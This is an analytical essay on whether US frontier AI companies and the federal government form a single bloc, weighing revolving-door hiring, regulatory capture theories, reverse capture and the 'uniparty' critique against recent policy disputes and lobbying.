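# Are US AI Companies an Arm of the State? The Revolving Door, Regulatory Capture and the "Uniparty" Critique

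## What the claim says and what would count against it

A few American companies, usually called frontier AI companies, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The main ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and xAI. The US government buys their products, regulates what they may sell abroad, tests some of their models, and helps finance the data centres and power stations the models need. Critics on the left and right hold that the companies and the government now act as one. Some add that it makes little difference whether Republicans or Democrats are in office.

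"The government" covers several bodies with different powers. The White House issues executive orders and sets general AI policy. The Commerce Department administers export controls, which require a licence before certain technology may reach foreign countries or foreign nationals. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. The Pentagon buys AI for the armed forces and can designate a supplier's product a supply chain risk, meaning a danger to national security, which bars it from specified government work. Congress writes statutes and could pass one to override (preempt) state AI laws. A few other businesses also matter, including the chip designer Nvidia, the military software supplier Palantir, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI and spends on elections.

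### Five claims in one

In its strongest form, the claim is that the same people staff the companies and the agencies. The companies get the subsidies, permits and light rules they ask for, and in return they do the state's work in war, surveillance and diplomacy. On this view, the companies compete commercially but not politically, and elections replace officials without changing the arrangement.

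*Why Silicon Valley stopped fighting the state and joined it* (Alpert, 2026) comes close to this. Alpert, who served three years in the Biden administration, compares American technology companies with Tencent and Alibaba, which have prospered by carrying out the Chinese state's projects. In return, they receive large contracts and guaranteed survival, and the Communist Party embeds itself in the companies to steer them. Alpert argues that American executives have bet that closeness to the government is the only safe business model left. But Alpert also writes that such an alliance never made much sense in the United States before Donald Trump, because the parties kept alternating in power and companies therefore kept to the political centre. This explanation centres on one president, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the parties are interchangeable.

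The claim contains several statements, any of which can be true while the others are false. A few terms help state them. The revolving door is the movement of people between government posts and the companies those posts regulate, fund or buy from. Regulatory capture, for which economists have formal theories, is policy that serves an industry against the public interest because the industry influenced it. It can produce strict rules that shut out competitors. When it produces weak rules or none, it is called deregulatory capture. In reverse capture, the state uses contracts, orders or threats to make private companies serve its purposes. Critics use "uniparty" for the idea that Republicans and Democrats act in practice as one party.

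| Part of the claim | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People move between the companies and government | Officials regularly join companies that their offices oversaw, funded or bought from, or arrive from them | Such moves are rare, or the posts had no bearing on the company |
| The companies bend policy their way | Officials abandon a policy they wanted after companies lobby against it | Companies lobby hard on something important and lose, or officials held the companies' view already |
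| The state directs the companies | A company gives up a stated position after an order or a threat | A company refuses and keeps both its position and its business |
| The companies act together | Rivals lobby jointly for the same rules | Rivals fund opposing candidates, or one accepts terms that another refused |
| The two parties pursue the same AI policy | A policy survives a change of party in the White House and draws votes from both sides | Votes follow party lines, or a new president repeals the last one's rules |

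The definition of the revolving door excludes some of the names that critics list. For example, an attack on the industry by the campaign group Guardrails, published on the progressive news site Common Dreams, names Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who worked in the Clinton White House. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so nobody in that White House could have regulated or paid it. Lehane's career shows that OpenAI hires people who know Democratic politics. Former Biden officials who went to AI companies fit the definition better.

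Capture and reverse capture are opposites only when they concern the same decision. A company could write its own tax breaks and still take orders about military use. The American Prospect's *Silicon Valley Needs Washington After All* (2026) describes both at once, with large government contracts, quick permits and quiet antitrust enforcement for the industry, and punishment for a company that resists. Anthropic refused to drop contractual limits on military use of its models, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. OpenAI then accepted the "any lawful purpose" wording that Anthropic had refused. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models. They were offline for 18 days, until Anthropic agreed to work with the government on safety protocols and report malicious activity.

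The magazine concludes that Anthropic became a collaborator because it had to. The episode is good evidence that the state can direct a company on safety procedures, but the Pentagon dispute began over military limits, which are a different matter. The episode also fits poorly with the idea that company and state are one, since a government does not need to threaten its own arm.

The companies act together on some issues but not others. They share an interest in building data centres, and in October 2026 OpenAI formed a lobbying group with the investment firms Blackstone and SoftBank. Its first task is to stop states from blocking data centres, according to *OpenAI, Blackstone, Softbank form US data center lobbying group* (Cawley, 2026). OpenAI is the only frontier AI company of the three. The companies disagree about regulation. People close to OpenAI and to Anthropic finance rival super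 PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the industry, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that this antagonism "really mirrors the corporate competition" between the two. Google and Meta back a different super PAC. But the camps seldom oppose each other directly. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a New York congressional primary was the only race so far in which both had fought. It also reported that AI companies had received very little for their money across 35 elections, which is evidence against capture through campaign spending.

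The parties also agree on some matters and not on others. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) attributes America's AI building boom to a bipartisan consensus, which voters were by then breaking. State regulation of AI never had such a consensus behind it. In 2025 Republicans in Congress proposed a moratorium that would have given states an incentive to pause enforcement of their AI laws. Democrats uniformly opposed it and Republicans were divided, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* lists among the opponents the left-wing senators Ed Markey and Bernie Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives, and the right-wing populists Steve Bannon and Marjorie Taylor Greene. These opponents agreed across party lines against what the industry wanted, so bipartisanship alone doesn't show who is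 in charge.

Money that goes to both parties is also ambiguous evidence. Fortune (2025) reported that Leading the Future, a $100 million super PAC network backed by OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz, would support friendly candidates in both parties. The donors are hedging by building ties to both parties so that they have access whoever wins, which they would not need to do if they thought the parties were identical. They may hope to make the parties alike on AI, but that would support the uniparty claim only if they succeeded. OSW (2026), a Polish research institute, describes a technology sector that spent years with the Democrats and has lately turned to the Republicans, a change companies would have little reason to make if the parties were the same.

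### Why ties do not establish control

The ties are not in doubt. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists federal investments in AI companies, tax credits for data centres, faster government adoption of AI, and sales that officials brokered with other countries. It also lists federal backing for a $1 billion loan to reopen the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, whose power will go to Microsoft's data centres.

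Every item on that list has more than one possible explanation. Companies may have lobbied for the support. Officials may have decided on their own that AI is a strategic asset and paid private firms to produce it. Or both sides may have wanted the same thing from the start, without either having to persuade the other. Similarly, a former official's job at an AI company could be a reward for past favours, a way to gain future access, or ordinary hiring in a field where few people understand both the models and the government. The existence of a tie doesn't establish which side influences the other, or whether either does.

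Better evidence comes from decisions on which a company and an agency initially wanted different things, because those decisions show who gave way. But a company with enough agenda-setting power, meaning influence over which problems and solutions policymakers consider at all, would rarely have to win an open dispute. Both complete capture and honest agreement would therefore produce little open conflict between an industry and its regulator. Telling the two apart requires evidence of how a policy originated, such as interviews with the people who drafted a rule or documents that show who first proposed it.

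Control also requires a reasonably unified government, and it is doubtful that the Trump White House qualifies. In January 2026 Elizabeth Troutman Mitchell, White House correspondent of the conservative Daily Signal, told Bannon that four coalitions were competing for the president's attention on AI. She said that one, led by the investor Marc Andreessen, wanted faster development, and that the other three had united against it (Perrotta, 2026, *Daily Signal Reporter Discusses White House’s AI Divide With Steve Bannon*). The accelerationists seem to have had more influence that spring. When more than 60 of Trump's allies, including Bannon, urged him in May to vet AI models before release, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the prevailing view inside the White House was instead to keep regulation light and overturn most state AI laws. That view is reasonably consistent with capture, but the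 Commerce Department acted against Anthropic only a month later.

### The word "uniparty"

The word "uniparty" goes back to a 1944 scandal over a forged letter that purported to show that Franklin D. Roosevelt had picked his Republican opponent, Wendell Willkie, for the 1940 election. Supporters of Ralph Nader's Green Party campaign revived the word in 2000, and Nader wrote of a "corporate uniparty" in a 2002 book. Bannon then brought it to the political right, using it for the Republican establishment, which he accused of working with Democrats to stop Trump from winning the 2016 nomination. Critics of established parties in Britain and Australia use it too.

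Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who ran for president as an independent in 2024 and later joined Trump's cabinet, attacked a "Trump/Biden Uniparty" that he said had handed democracy to BlackRock and other corporate donors. The Democratic Strategist, a Democratic political site, answered with an analysis by Geoffrey Skelley of FiveThirtyEight. Skelley wrote that the voting records of Democrats and Republicans in Congress have grown further apart, and that the country is arguably further from a uniparty than at any other time in its modern history. His evidence refutes the idea that the parties agree on everything, but it is weaker against the narrower idea that they agree on a few subjects that matter to large donors, since those subjects may never come to a vote.

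Elon Musk, xAI's founder, also used the word "uniparty" in July 2025, when he announced his own third party. He was complaining about federal spending.

### Who makes the argument about AI

The critics of AI policy in the paragraphs that follow make the uniparty argument, or part of it, without the word.

The fullest version of the claim on the right is a column by the podcast host Daniel Horowitz in The Blaze (2026). Horowitz writes that on data centres "the establishments of both parties have largely sided with Big Tech" against the communities that live beside them, and gives examples from both parties. In Virginia, the Democrat Abigail Spanberger campaigned on reining in data centres, but as governor she appointed a commission that Horowitz calls stacked with industry people. In Ohio, Republicans had promised to repeal tax breaks that had cost the state $2 billion in a year, but a legislative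 committee adjourned without doing so. In Maine, the Democratic governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a moratorium on data centres that the legislature had passed.

Horowitz blames campaign money, which he says has more influence on politicians as they rise. The evidence for this motive is thin and rests largely on a remark by Brendan Steinhauser, a Republican consultant and anti-AI activist who signed the May letter to Trump. The American Prospect gives another reason for the Maine veto, which is that the moratorium would have covered a project the governor favoured. Legislators in Maine and New York did pass moratoriums, so the division Horowitz describes is between leaders and lower-ranking politicians in both parties.

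Other Republicans accuse only their own side. When Trump proposed in November 2025 to bar states from regulating AI companies, Senator Josh Hawley and Governors Ron DeSantis and Sarah Huckabee Sanders were among those who said he had abandoned his base for Big Tech (Nusca, 2025, *Top Republicans reject Trump proposal to ban state AI regulation*). They were alleging capture, but the fact that prominent Republicans made the accusation is evidence against a uniparty.

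The nearest counterpart to Horowitz on the left is *EcoAction Says No to Data Centers*, a statement by a Green Party committee. It accuses Democratic and Republican leaders of letting "destructive and extractive industries write regulations" in exchange for revenue and contributions, and concludes that large data centres must be banned because nobody in power can be trusted to regulate them. Guardrails, the group that wrote in Common Dreams, has similar complaints about Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt, who run Leading the Future. Vlasto was press secretary to the Democratic senator Chuck Schumer, and Moffatt is a Republican strategist. But Guardrails wants Democrats to fight the industry, which would be pointless advice if the parties could not differ.

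Left-wing critics also disagree about who has captured whom. The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* (2026) describes "a corporate takeover of state capacity". Jacobin's *The Big Tech Deep State* argues the reverse, that the security apparatus created computers for war, to break codes and calculate artillery fire, and is now regaining control of them.

The Bloomberg columnist Dave Lee makes a more testable argument. The White House said its plan to override state AI laws was needed to keep China from racing ahead. Lee (2025), in *Big Tech Always Gets Its Way With This White House*, objects that the White House ignores the danger from China as soon as American companies want to sell there. If officials cite that danger only when it helps the companies, the companies' interest explains the policy better than the danger does.

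Democrats may be cautious about confronting AI companies for reasons other than collusion. Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026) describes a party divided between a populist stance against technology billionaires and a friendlier one. It also reports that advocacy groups objected to the deep ties between Big Tech and the leaders of a new House Democratic commission on AI. In *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026), five Democratic strategists blame their party's reluctance to confront the industry on big money, but also on timid leaders, short-term campaign incentives and old economic instincts. In a poll that Winsor cites, 62% of swing voters trusted neither party to manage the effects of Big Tech, social media and AI. Voters can distrust each party for different reasons, so the poll is better evidence of how many might be receptive to the uniparty argument than of whether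 the argument is true.

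## Theories of who controls whom

Horowitz, the Green Party committee and the other critics agree that AI companies and the government are too close, but they seldom explain how this lets one control the other. Economists have studied that question for more than fifty years, mostly by looking at railways, airlines, trucking and electricity. Political economists have since proposed theories specifically about technology companies. Some of these theories put the companies in charge and others the state, so they have different implications for hiring, rules, contracts and elections.

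### Regulation as something an industry buys

Most economists once assumed that governments regulate to correct market failures. George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, came to doubt this after studying electricity regulation with Claire Friedland. They found no evidence that it had lowered prices for consumers, according to ProMarket (2022), a publication of the university's Stigler Center. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The article became the standard reference for the idea of "regulatory capture", although Stigler never used the phrase in it, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*.

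Stigler treated regulation as a good with buyers and sellers. The state has a power to coerce that companies lack, and Stigler listed four benefits an industry can seek from it: money, barriers against new competitors, measures that hurt substitutes or help complementary products, and fixed prices. Industries usually prefer barriers to money, because new firms would enter to claim a share of any subsidy. Stigler's example was the quota on oil imports, which cost Americans about $5 billion a year in higher prices. A cash payment of $2.5 billion would have been worth as much to refiners if they had not had to share it with new entrants. By the same reasoning, an established AI company might gain more from a licence that few companies could obtain than from a tax credit that anyone could claim.

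Politicians are the sellers, and they need votes and resources. An industry can offer them campaign contributions, fundraising and jobs for party workers. Politicians have little to gain by refusing, since the people who pay for each favour rarely notice it, while an industry that is turned down will back a more obliging candidate at the next election.

Stigler also considered a party without effective competition, which would invite industries to request protection but charge them more for it. Ordinarily, the threat that voters will elect the other party keeps the price down. If Republicans and Democrats acted as one, as the uniparty critique claims, AI companies would therefore pay more for favours and would have a reason to prefer two competing parties.

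Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their business, while farmers, who owned nearly a million trucks, wanted high ones. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers had more of them, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These factors explained about half the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. This is decent evidence that organised interests affected the rules. But a state acting in the public interest would also allow heavier trucks on better roads, and farmers were evidently able to resist the railways. Stigler called the results of a second test, on when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, "not robust".

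The theory explains change less well. Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated the airlines, had not let any new trunk airline start since 1938. Yet Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, over the objections of most large carriers, and later abolished the board. Crandall writes in *Economic Rents as a Barrier to Deregulation* that such theories are not much help in predicting when regulation or deregulation will succeed.

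### Why a small group can defeat a large one

Stigler drew his explanation of why industries win from Mancur Olson, an economist who studied how groups organise. According to ProMarket's (2021) summary, Olson argued that a compact group of producers can act together more easily than scattered consumers can. This advantage can let producers defeat a rule that would benefit the country.

Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $2 billion each and benefit 250 million people by $60 each. The country would gain $5 billion overall. Suppose also that a $200 million campaign for or against the rule would change its chance of passing by ten percentage points.

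| Invented example | Five companies | 250 million people |
|---|---|---|
| Stake of each member | $2 billion | $60 |
| Stake of the whole group | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Value to each member of a ten-point change in the odds | $200 million | $6 |
| Each member's equal share of the campaign's cost | $40 million | 80 cents |

The campaign is a bargain for both groups. Each company would spend $40 million for an expected gain of $200 million, and a single company could pay for the whole campaign and still break even. Members of the public would get an even better return on their 80 cents. But somebody would have to collect that money from 250 million people, and anyone who refused to pay would still benefit from the rule. Just finding out what the rule does could take an hour, which most people value at more than $6. So only the companies run a campaign, although the public has more at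 stake.

Real disputes are less one-sided. Foundations and advocacy groups can campaign on the public's behalf, an opposing industry may have billions at stake, and a politician can win votes by drawing attention to the rule. The companies may also disagree. If the rule cost one of them $1 billion and its rivals $2.25 billion each, the total would be the same, but the first company might support the rule because it would gain customers from the others.

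### Limits on what an industry can get

Sam Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model. A politician in the model tries to maximise M, the balance of support over opposition:

M = n × f − (N − n) × h

Here N is the number of voters and n is the number who benefit from a policy. The probability that a beneficiary supports the politician is f, and the probability that someone who bears the cost opposes the politician is h. A larger benefit per person raises f, and a larger cost per person raises h. The beneficiaries can spend some of their gains to placate those who bear the cost, which lowers h but leaves the beneficiaries with less.

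Peltzman concluded that the costs of politics limit both the size of the winning group and the amount it can gain. In the invented example, a politician could drop the rule and lose little support because few people would miss $60. If the companies also asked for immunity from lawsuits, at a cost of $600 per person, many more people would notice and object. The politician would stop granting favours when another one would lose as much support from the public as it won from the companies. Regulators in the model therefore compromise, for instance by setting prices above the competitive level but below the monopoly level. The Fraser Institute's *The Essential UCLA School of Economics* (2023) describes regulators as people who seek political support for themselves, in contrast to the older picture of all-knowing servants of the public.

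This version fits the politics of data centres better than Stigler's, because it implies that companies will get less once voters are angry, even if their lobbyists are as busy as before. But it is harder to refute, because if influential industries sometimes lose, a single defeat is weak evidence that an industry lacks influence.

Peltzman's later reading of Stigler is less absolute, according to Conversable Economist (2022), a blog by the economist Timothy Taylor. Peltzman notes that rules with real benefits can still reduce competition. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving new drugs safe and effective more easily than small ones, and the costs of the 2010 Dodd-Frank banking reforms drove out many smaller banks. A rule can therefore favor large companies even if they never asked for it.

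In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, described how a rule can draw support from both moral campaigners and people who profit from it. Baptists in the American South wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers wanted the same ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The two groups never needed to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the ban, and the bootleggers could offer them money.

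Such coalitions may exist on both sides of AI policy. People who fear dangerous models may want the same licensing rule as a large company that can easily afford to comply with it. People who fear that China will overtake the US may want the same light rules as a company that would save money under them. The Baptists in Yandle's story could still be right, because a rule can be good for the public even when a company supports it for selfish reasons. Finding a "bootlegger" is therefore a reason to examine a rule rather than reject it.

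These models cover little of what happens inside an agency. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews a second family of models with three levels: a legislature, an agency and a company. The company knows more about its own costs than the agency does, and the agency knows more than the legislature. If the agency discovers that the company could meet a stricter standard cheaply, the company gains from the agency's silence and might reward it, for example with a future job. The legislature can respond by rewarding officials for what they reveal, or by designing rules that make their silence worth less. The same problem could arise in AI, where a testing body such as CAISI depends on developers for access to their AI models and for information about them.

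Dal Bó also covers models in which companies lobby by providing information and models in which they threaten officials. A company that can credibly threaten to fund an official's opponent may never have to spend the money. Campaign spending is therefore an imperfect measure of influence, since it would not include the most effective threats.

### What would prove capture

Dal Bó called empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce" in 2006. Allegations have been plentiful. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complain that people often infer capture from little more than a motive and a convenient outcome. They reserve the word for cases in which an industry deliberately and repeatedly pushes regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove such a case, they would require:

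- a "defeasible" account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could show to be wrong
- a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's
- deliberate action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The last requirement is the hardest to meet, and many accusers skip it. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves money from some people to others, so anyone who looks for winners will find them. In an 1892 letter, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law that created the new Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it grew older. Carpenter and Moss observe that the letter contains only a prediction, though scholars have quoted it ever since as evidence of capture.

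In a famous case from 1927, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the band of frequencies open to broadcasters, and historians attributed the decision to existing stations that wanted to keep competitors out. Moss and Carpenter report in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that a re-examination found essentially no evidence for this. Listeners and equipment makers had supported the decision too, because it kept costs down and reception clear. Moss and Carpenter consider airline regulation the closest American case to a full demonstration of capture, but they find that even there, proof that the industry caused the policy is elusive.

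Such a demanding standard will miss some real capture, as Carpenter and Moss admit, but they worry more about false accusations, which they think are far more common. The hardest cases involve what the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture, in which officials come to share an industry's assumptions without any bribe or threat. An official who believes that the United States must beat China in AI may have got the idea from AI companies, intelligence reports or newspapers. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if companies had set out to spread the belief for their own benefit and the resulting policy harmed the public.

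They also distinguish weak capture, which reduces the value of a rule, from strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than having no rule. The rule in the invented example has a net gain of $5 billion. If lobbying reduced that gain by $3 billion, the capture would be weak and the rule would still be worth having. If lobbying reduced it by $6 billion, the capture would be strong, and Congress would do better to replace or repeal the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, but their evidence comes from older industries, and mostly from agencies with established procedures and a long public record. The United States has few such agencies for AI.

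Officials may also have a legitimate reason to side with an industry. Moss and Carpenter describe a model by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which regulators of a very complex industry must rely on companies for specialised information. As a result, their decisions tend to favour the companies even when the regulators are trying to serve the public. Such regulation may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

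### When licensing and deregulation both look like capture

Critics have accused AI companies of capture both for seeking regulation and for avoiding it. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed that the government license the most powerful models, and critics answered that licences would shut out smaller competitors. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) argues more generally that legislatures and agencies are slow and open to organised interests, so companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to restrain them. Because new rules for each new technology then protect established companies, Dickinson would rely mainly on existing general law, such as the law of fraud, contract and liability for harm.

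Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also opposes a central AI regulator, partly for political reasons. Ball adds that as the technology improves, rules for models above a fixed threshold will cover many more models, including those of small companies that may be unable to comply. Ball proposes instead that government-authorised private bodies certify developers who volunteer, and that certified developers be protected from lawsuits over users' misuse of their products. Someone who worries about deregulatory capture could object that AI companies would lobby for this protection.

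Carpenter and Moss call deregulatory capture "corrosive" and believe it has become more common than the kind that shuts out competitors. One of its tools is preemption. In the 1990s and early 2000s, federal bank regulators overrode state mortgage laws for the banks they supervised, much as the White House now wants to override state AI laws. But Carpenter and Moss consider deregulation less likely to be capture when voters have approved it. Trump's January 2025 revocation of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is therefore harder to call capture, because the Republican platform had promised the repeal before the 2024 election.

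Common Wealth, a British think tank, sees the industry's influence in both Biden's order and its repeal. Its *US Big Tech and the US Government* (2026) argues that the order mainly restricted harmful uses of AI and did not make companies disclose their training data. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had favoured regulating applications in an interview a few months earlier. The repeal then freed the companies from restrictions and compliance costs. Both policies suited large companies in some respects, but the match between Nadella's view and the order falls well short of the Carpenter and Moss standard. Officials may have chosen to regulate uses for their own reasons, and the interview is not evidence of what they would have done otherwise.

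If strict rules, mild rules and no rules all count as evidence of capture, no evidence could count against the capture hypothesis. In *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, Wallach calls capture a "rather undisciplined political idea". Democracy Journal's *Getting Regulation Right* (2015) also reports his objection that people who allege capture don't have to explain what is wrong with a policy, because they can dismiss its defenders as tools of the industry.

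Still, companies could have captured policy in both directions at different times. A company that expects Congress to regulate may lobby for rules it can accept, then for none once a friendlier president takes office. Common Wealth describes roughly this strategy. The account is coherent, and evidence that companies' private plans matched what they later obtained could support it. That evidence has to show what a company wanted before the decision, because almost any outcome can be made to look desirable afterwards.

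Anyone alleging capture also has to name the company that benefits. Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about regulation, so most policies will please one of them, and an accuser who blames "the industry" can nearly always find a beneficiary. This is Noll's problem again. Accusers also need to state what they think the public interest is. People who expect great benefits from rapid AI progress think licensing departs from the public interest, while people who expect disasters think deregulation does. Calling each other's preferred policy "capture" doesn't settle their dispute, which is mostly about how dangerous AI is.

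Those details make each accusation refutable. The claim that large companies captured policy through licensing would fail if officials had drafted the licences before any company asked for them, or if the large companies had fought them. The claim of deregulatory capture would fail if officials had wanted to deregulate all along, or if the companies had asked for stricter rules and lost. The broad claim that industry has captured AI policy can't be refuted this way, and there is no agreed measure of capture to settle it. A ProMarket contributor lists the lack of such a measure, and of qualified people to apply one without bias, among the obstacles to preventing capture.

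### Partnership theories

Capture theory assumes that the regulator and the company have different jobs. Several newer theories start from the idea that governments and technology companies need each other, above all in the rivalry between the United States and China.

One theory is state platform capitalism. A platform is a company such as Google or Alibaba whose software connects buyers, sellers, advertisers and other users. It sets the rules for their dealings and collects data about them, which gives it some of the powers of a government. According to the theory, the US and Chinese governments have both learned to use that power. Each shields its platforms from foreign regulators, subsidises them and buys from them, and gains influence wherever people depend on them. The 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face an American ban addressed a suspected security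 risk, but it also helped American competitors. On this theory, governments clash with their own companies, but their shared interest abroad matters more.

Common Wealth uses a related idea, weaponised interdependence, which the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman introduced. A government can exploit a chokepoint when companies from its country dominate something that others need, such as the design of advanced chips. It can also exploit the information those companies gain when the world's data passes through their networks. Common Wealth's example is the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor lost access to a Microsoft email account after an American executive order.

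These theories can explain bipartisan policy without bribery or a uniparty, because the rivalry with China continues whoever wins an election. They have more trouble explaining export controls on chips, which cost American companies foreign sales. A supporter can reply that Washington accepts these losses to keep its lead, but that would mean national security guides the policy at the companies' expense.

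The theory of a digital-military-industrial complex concerns a narrower partnership. President Dwight Eisenhower warned in 1961 of a military-industrial complex, an alliance between the armed forces and the weapons industry. Supporters of the newer theory argue that cloud and AI companies have formed a similar alliance, but with more bargaining power than weapons makers had. Weapons makers depended on the Pentagon for much of their income, whereas Amazon, Microsoft and Google earn most of theirs from civilian customers, and the military wants technology they developed for those customers. In return for supplying the military, the companies gain contracts, a chance to test products in war, and a government with reasons not to regulate them harshly. The theory therefore implies that restrictions become less likely as the military relies more on these companies.

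The Pentagon's direct payments are small relative to the largest companies' revenue, according to Common Wealth's figures. Microsoft's active Pentagon contracts in fiscal year 2025 were worth just over $1.5 billion, about half a percent of its 2024 revenue. Amazon's cloud business had $573 million, less than 0.1 percent of Amazon's revenue. Some intelligence work is secret, so the true totals may be higher, but the Pentagon clearly cannot control companies of this size just by threatening to stop paying them. Common Wealth suggests that the companies want political support, including help against foreign regulators, more than income. This reasoning applies less well to smaller suppliers such as Palantir, which had $1 billion in contracts and is far smaller than Microsoft.

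Common Wealth's own theory is that the government and the largest technology companies are "frenemies" in a ruling coalition. They increase each other's power over everyone else while competing with each other for power. Trump has threatened tariffs on countries that tax or regulate American technology companies, and his administration has promised to expand the power grid for data centres. But the government took a 10% stake in the chipmaker Intel and demanded a 25% fee on certain Nvidia sales to China. Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers in a consumer-protection case. Google lost a major antitrust case, but the court did not make it sell any of its business.

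The "frenemy" theory is hard to test because both friendship and hostility fit it. Common Wealth interprets the Commerce Department's temporary ban on foreign use of some Anthropic models as both a use of American power over other countries and a show of strength within the coalition. But the theory does exclude some outcomes, since under it the companies accept penalties only when these leave their power largely intact. A court-ordered break-up of Google, or a law that seriously limited the cloud companies, would be strong evidence against it.

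### Dependence and reverse capture

Common Wealth expects the companies to become the stronger side because so much of the government runs on their systems. *Infrastructural Capture* (Späth and Molinero Junior, 2025) describes the process as a cycle. An agency hands a complex task to a company that can do it better, then comes to depend on the company's equipment and expertise. That dependence gives the company political leverage, which it uses to win more work.

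Späth and Molinero Junior distinguish privatisation, which moves a task into private hands, from state capture, which moves the power to make decisions. A company that stores an agency's records has taken over a task, but this amounts to capture only if the company can also influence what the agency decides. Späth and Molinero Junior contrast today's technology companies with the United Fruit Company, which built railways and ports in Central America in the early twentieth century and intervened in the region's politics. United Fruit was powerful, but the US government never needed it to run government offices.

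The best evidence for this theory would be a case where an agency dropped a demand because it could not replace a supplier. The theory probably fits cloud computing better than AI models, because moving an agency's records and software to another cloud takes a long time, while several companies sell models of similar ability. For example, OpenAI was ready to supply the Pentagon when Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms.

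Reverse capture is the theory that the state controls the companies. Stigler allowed for something like it in 1971, when he wrote that an industry might be "singled out by the state to be used for alien purposes". The fullest recent version is *The battle for AI sovereignty* (2026) by ECAEF, a free-market foundation in Liechtenstein. ECAEF argues that once a technology affects military power, governments will not let a private company decide how they may use it. Washington can threaten the company with the loss of contracts or a security designation instead of nationalising it, and its competitors will learn from the example even if the courts later side with the company.

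ECAEF compares this with China, where the Communist Party has committees inside major firms. American officials use different methods, but ECAEF argues that the result is similar in a security crisis. It thinks AI companies will most likely stay private but accept the government's terms. It sees a smaller chance that voters will push Congress to limit the president's powers over AI companies, and a still smaller chance of an exodus of safety-minded companies. It considers a law that would let companies enforce limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance the least likely outcome.

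Evidence for reverse capture should meet the same standard as evidence for ordinary capture. It should establish a company's original policy, show that the policy changed, and show that the cause was government pressure rather than profit, competition, or a change of mind among the company's leaders. Any customer can reject a supplier's conditions, so a government that does so has not captured the supplier. Coercion begins when officials threaten business unrelated to the disputed contract. ECAEF relies heavily on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which sued instead of giving way. ECAEF also cites a Wall Street Journal report that the military used Claude in operations against Iran during the lawsuit, which suggests that the government depended on the company it was punishing.

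### What each theory predicts

*The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) sorts events by whether the state or a company acts, and by whether the action strengthens or weakens the other. It does not conclude that either side is in control. The state strengthens companies with subsidies and weakens them with antitrust cases. Companies strengthen the state by supplying surveillance software and weaken its oversight by refusing to reveal how they built a model. All of these can happen in the same year, so one episode cannot settle who controls whom in general. Singh and Reuel concede that it is often unclear whether companies weaken the state intentionally.

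Another possibility is pluralism, the view that many groups compete for influence and none wins consistently. Moss and Carpenter cite some evidence for it from mine safety, where changes in political leadership and public attention, and not just industry influence, affected enforcement.

Nearly all of these theories predict that people will move between companies and government, so personnel records alone cannot distinguish them. Open conflicts between companies and the state are more informative, because dependence theory predicts that the supplier will usually win and reverse capture predicts that the state will. Elections also help distinguish the theories. Pluralism predicts that AI policy will change with the party in power, Peltzman's theory predicts a more limited shift, and most of the others predict that the main features of policy will survive. Not every theory covers all five subjects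 in the table, so some entries are inferences from the theories' arguments.

| Theory | Personnel | Rules | Contracts | Conflict | Change of governing party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture through barriers to competitors (Stigler) | Helpful officials later find jobs in the industry | Licences and duties that only large companies can easily meet | Terms favour established suppliers | Small competitors complain while large companies and regulators agree | Little change, since both parties sell favours |
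| Capture limited by voters (Peltzman) | Industry allies share posts with people who answer to other groups | Compromises that become less generous as voters take notice | Officials drop deals that become unpopular | More of it as public attention grows | Policy shifts with each party's supporters but remains a compromise |
| Deregulatory capture | Industry allies run the agencies that oversee it | Weak, unenforced or preempted rules | Few conditions on suppliers | Mostly between federal officials and states or advocacy groups | Enforcement stays weak whatever the new party promised |
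| State platform capitalism | People move both ways, especially in trade and security posts | Strict for foreign rivals and light for American companies | Support for American companies' expansion abroad | Minor compared with shared interests abroad | Policy lasts as long as the rivalry with China |
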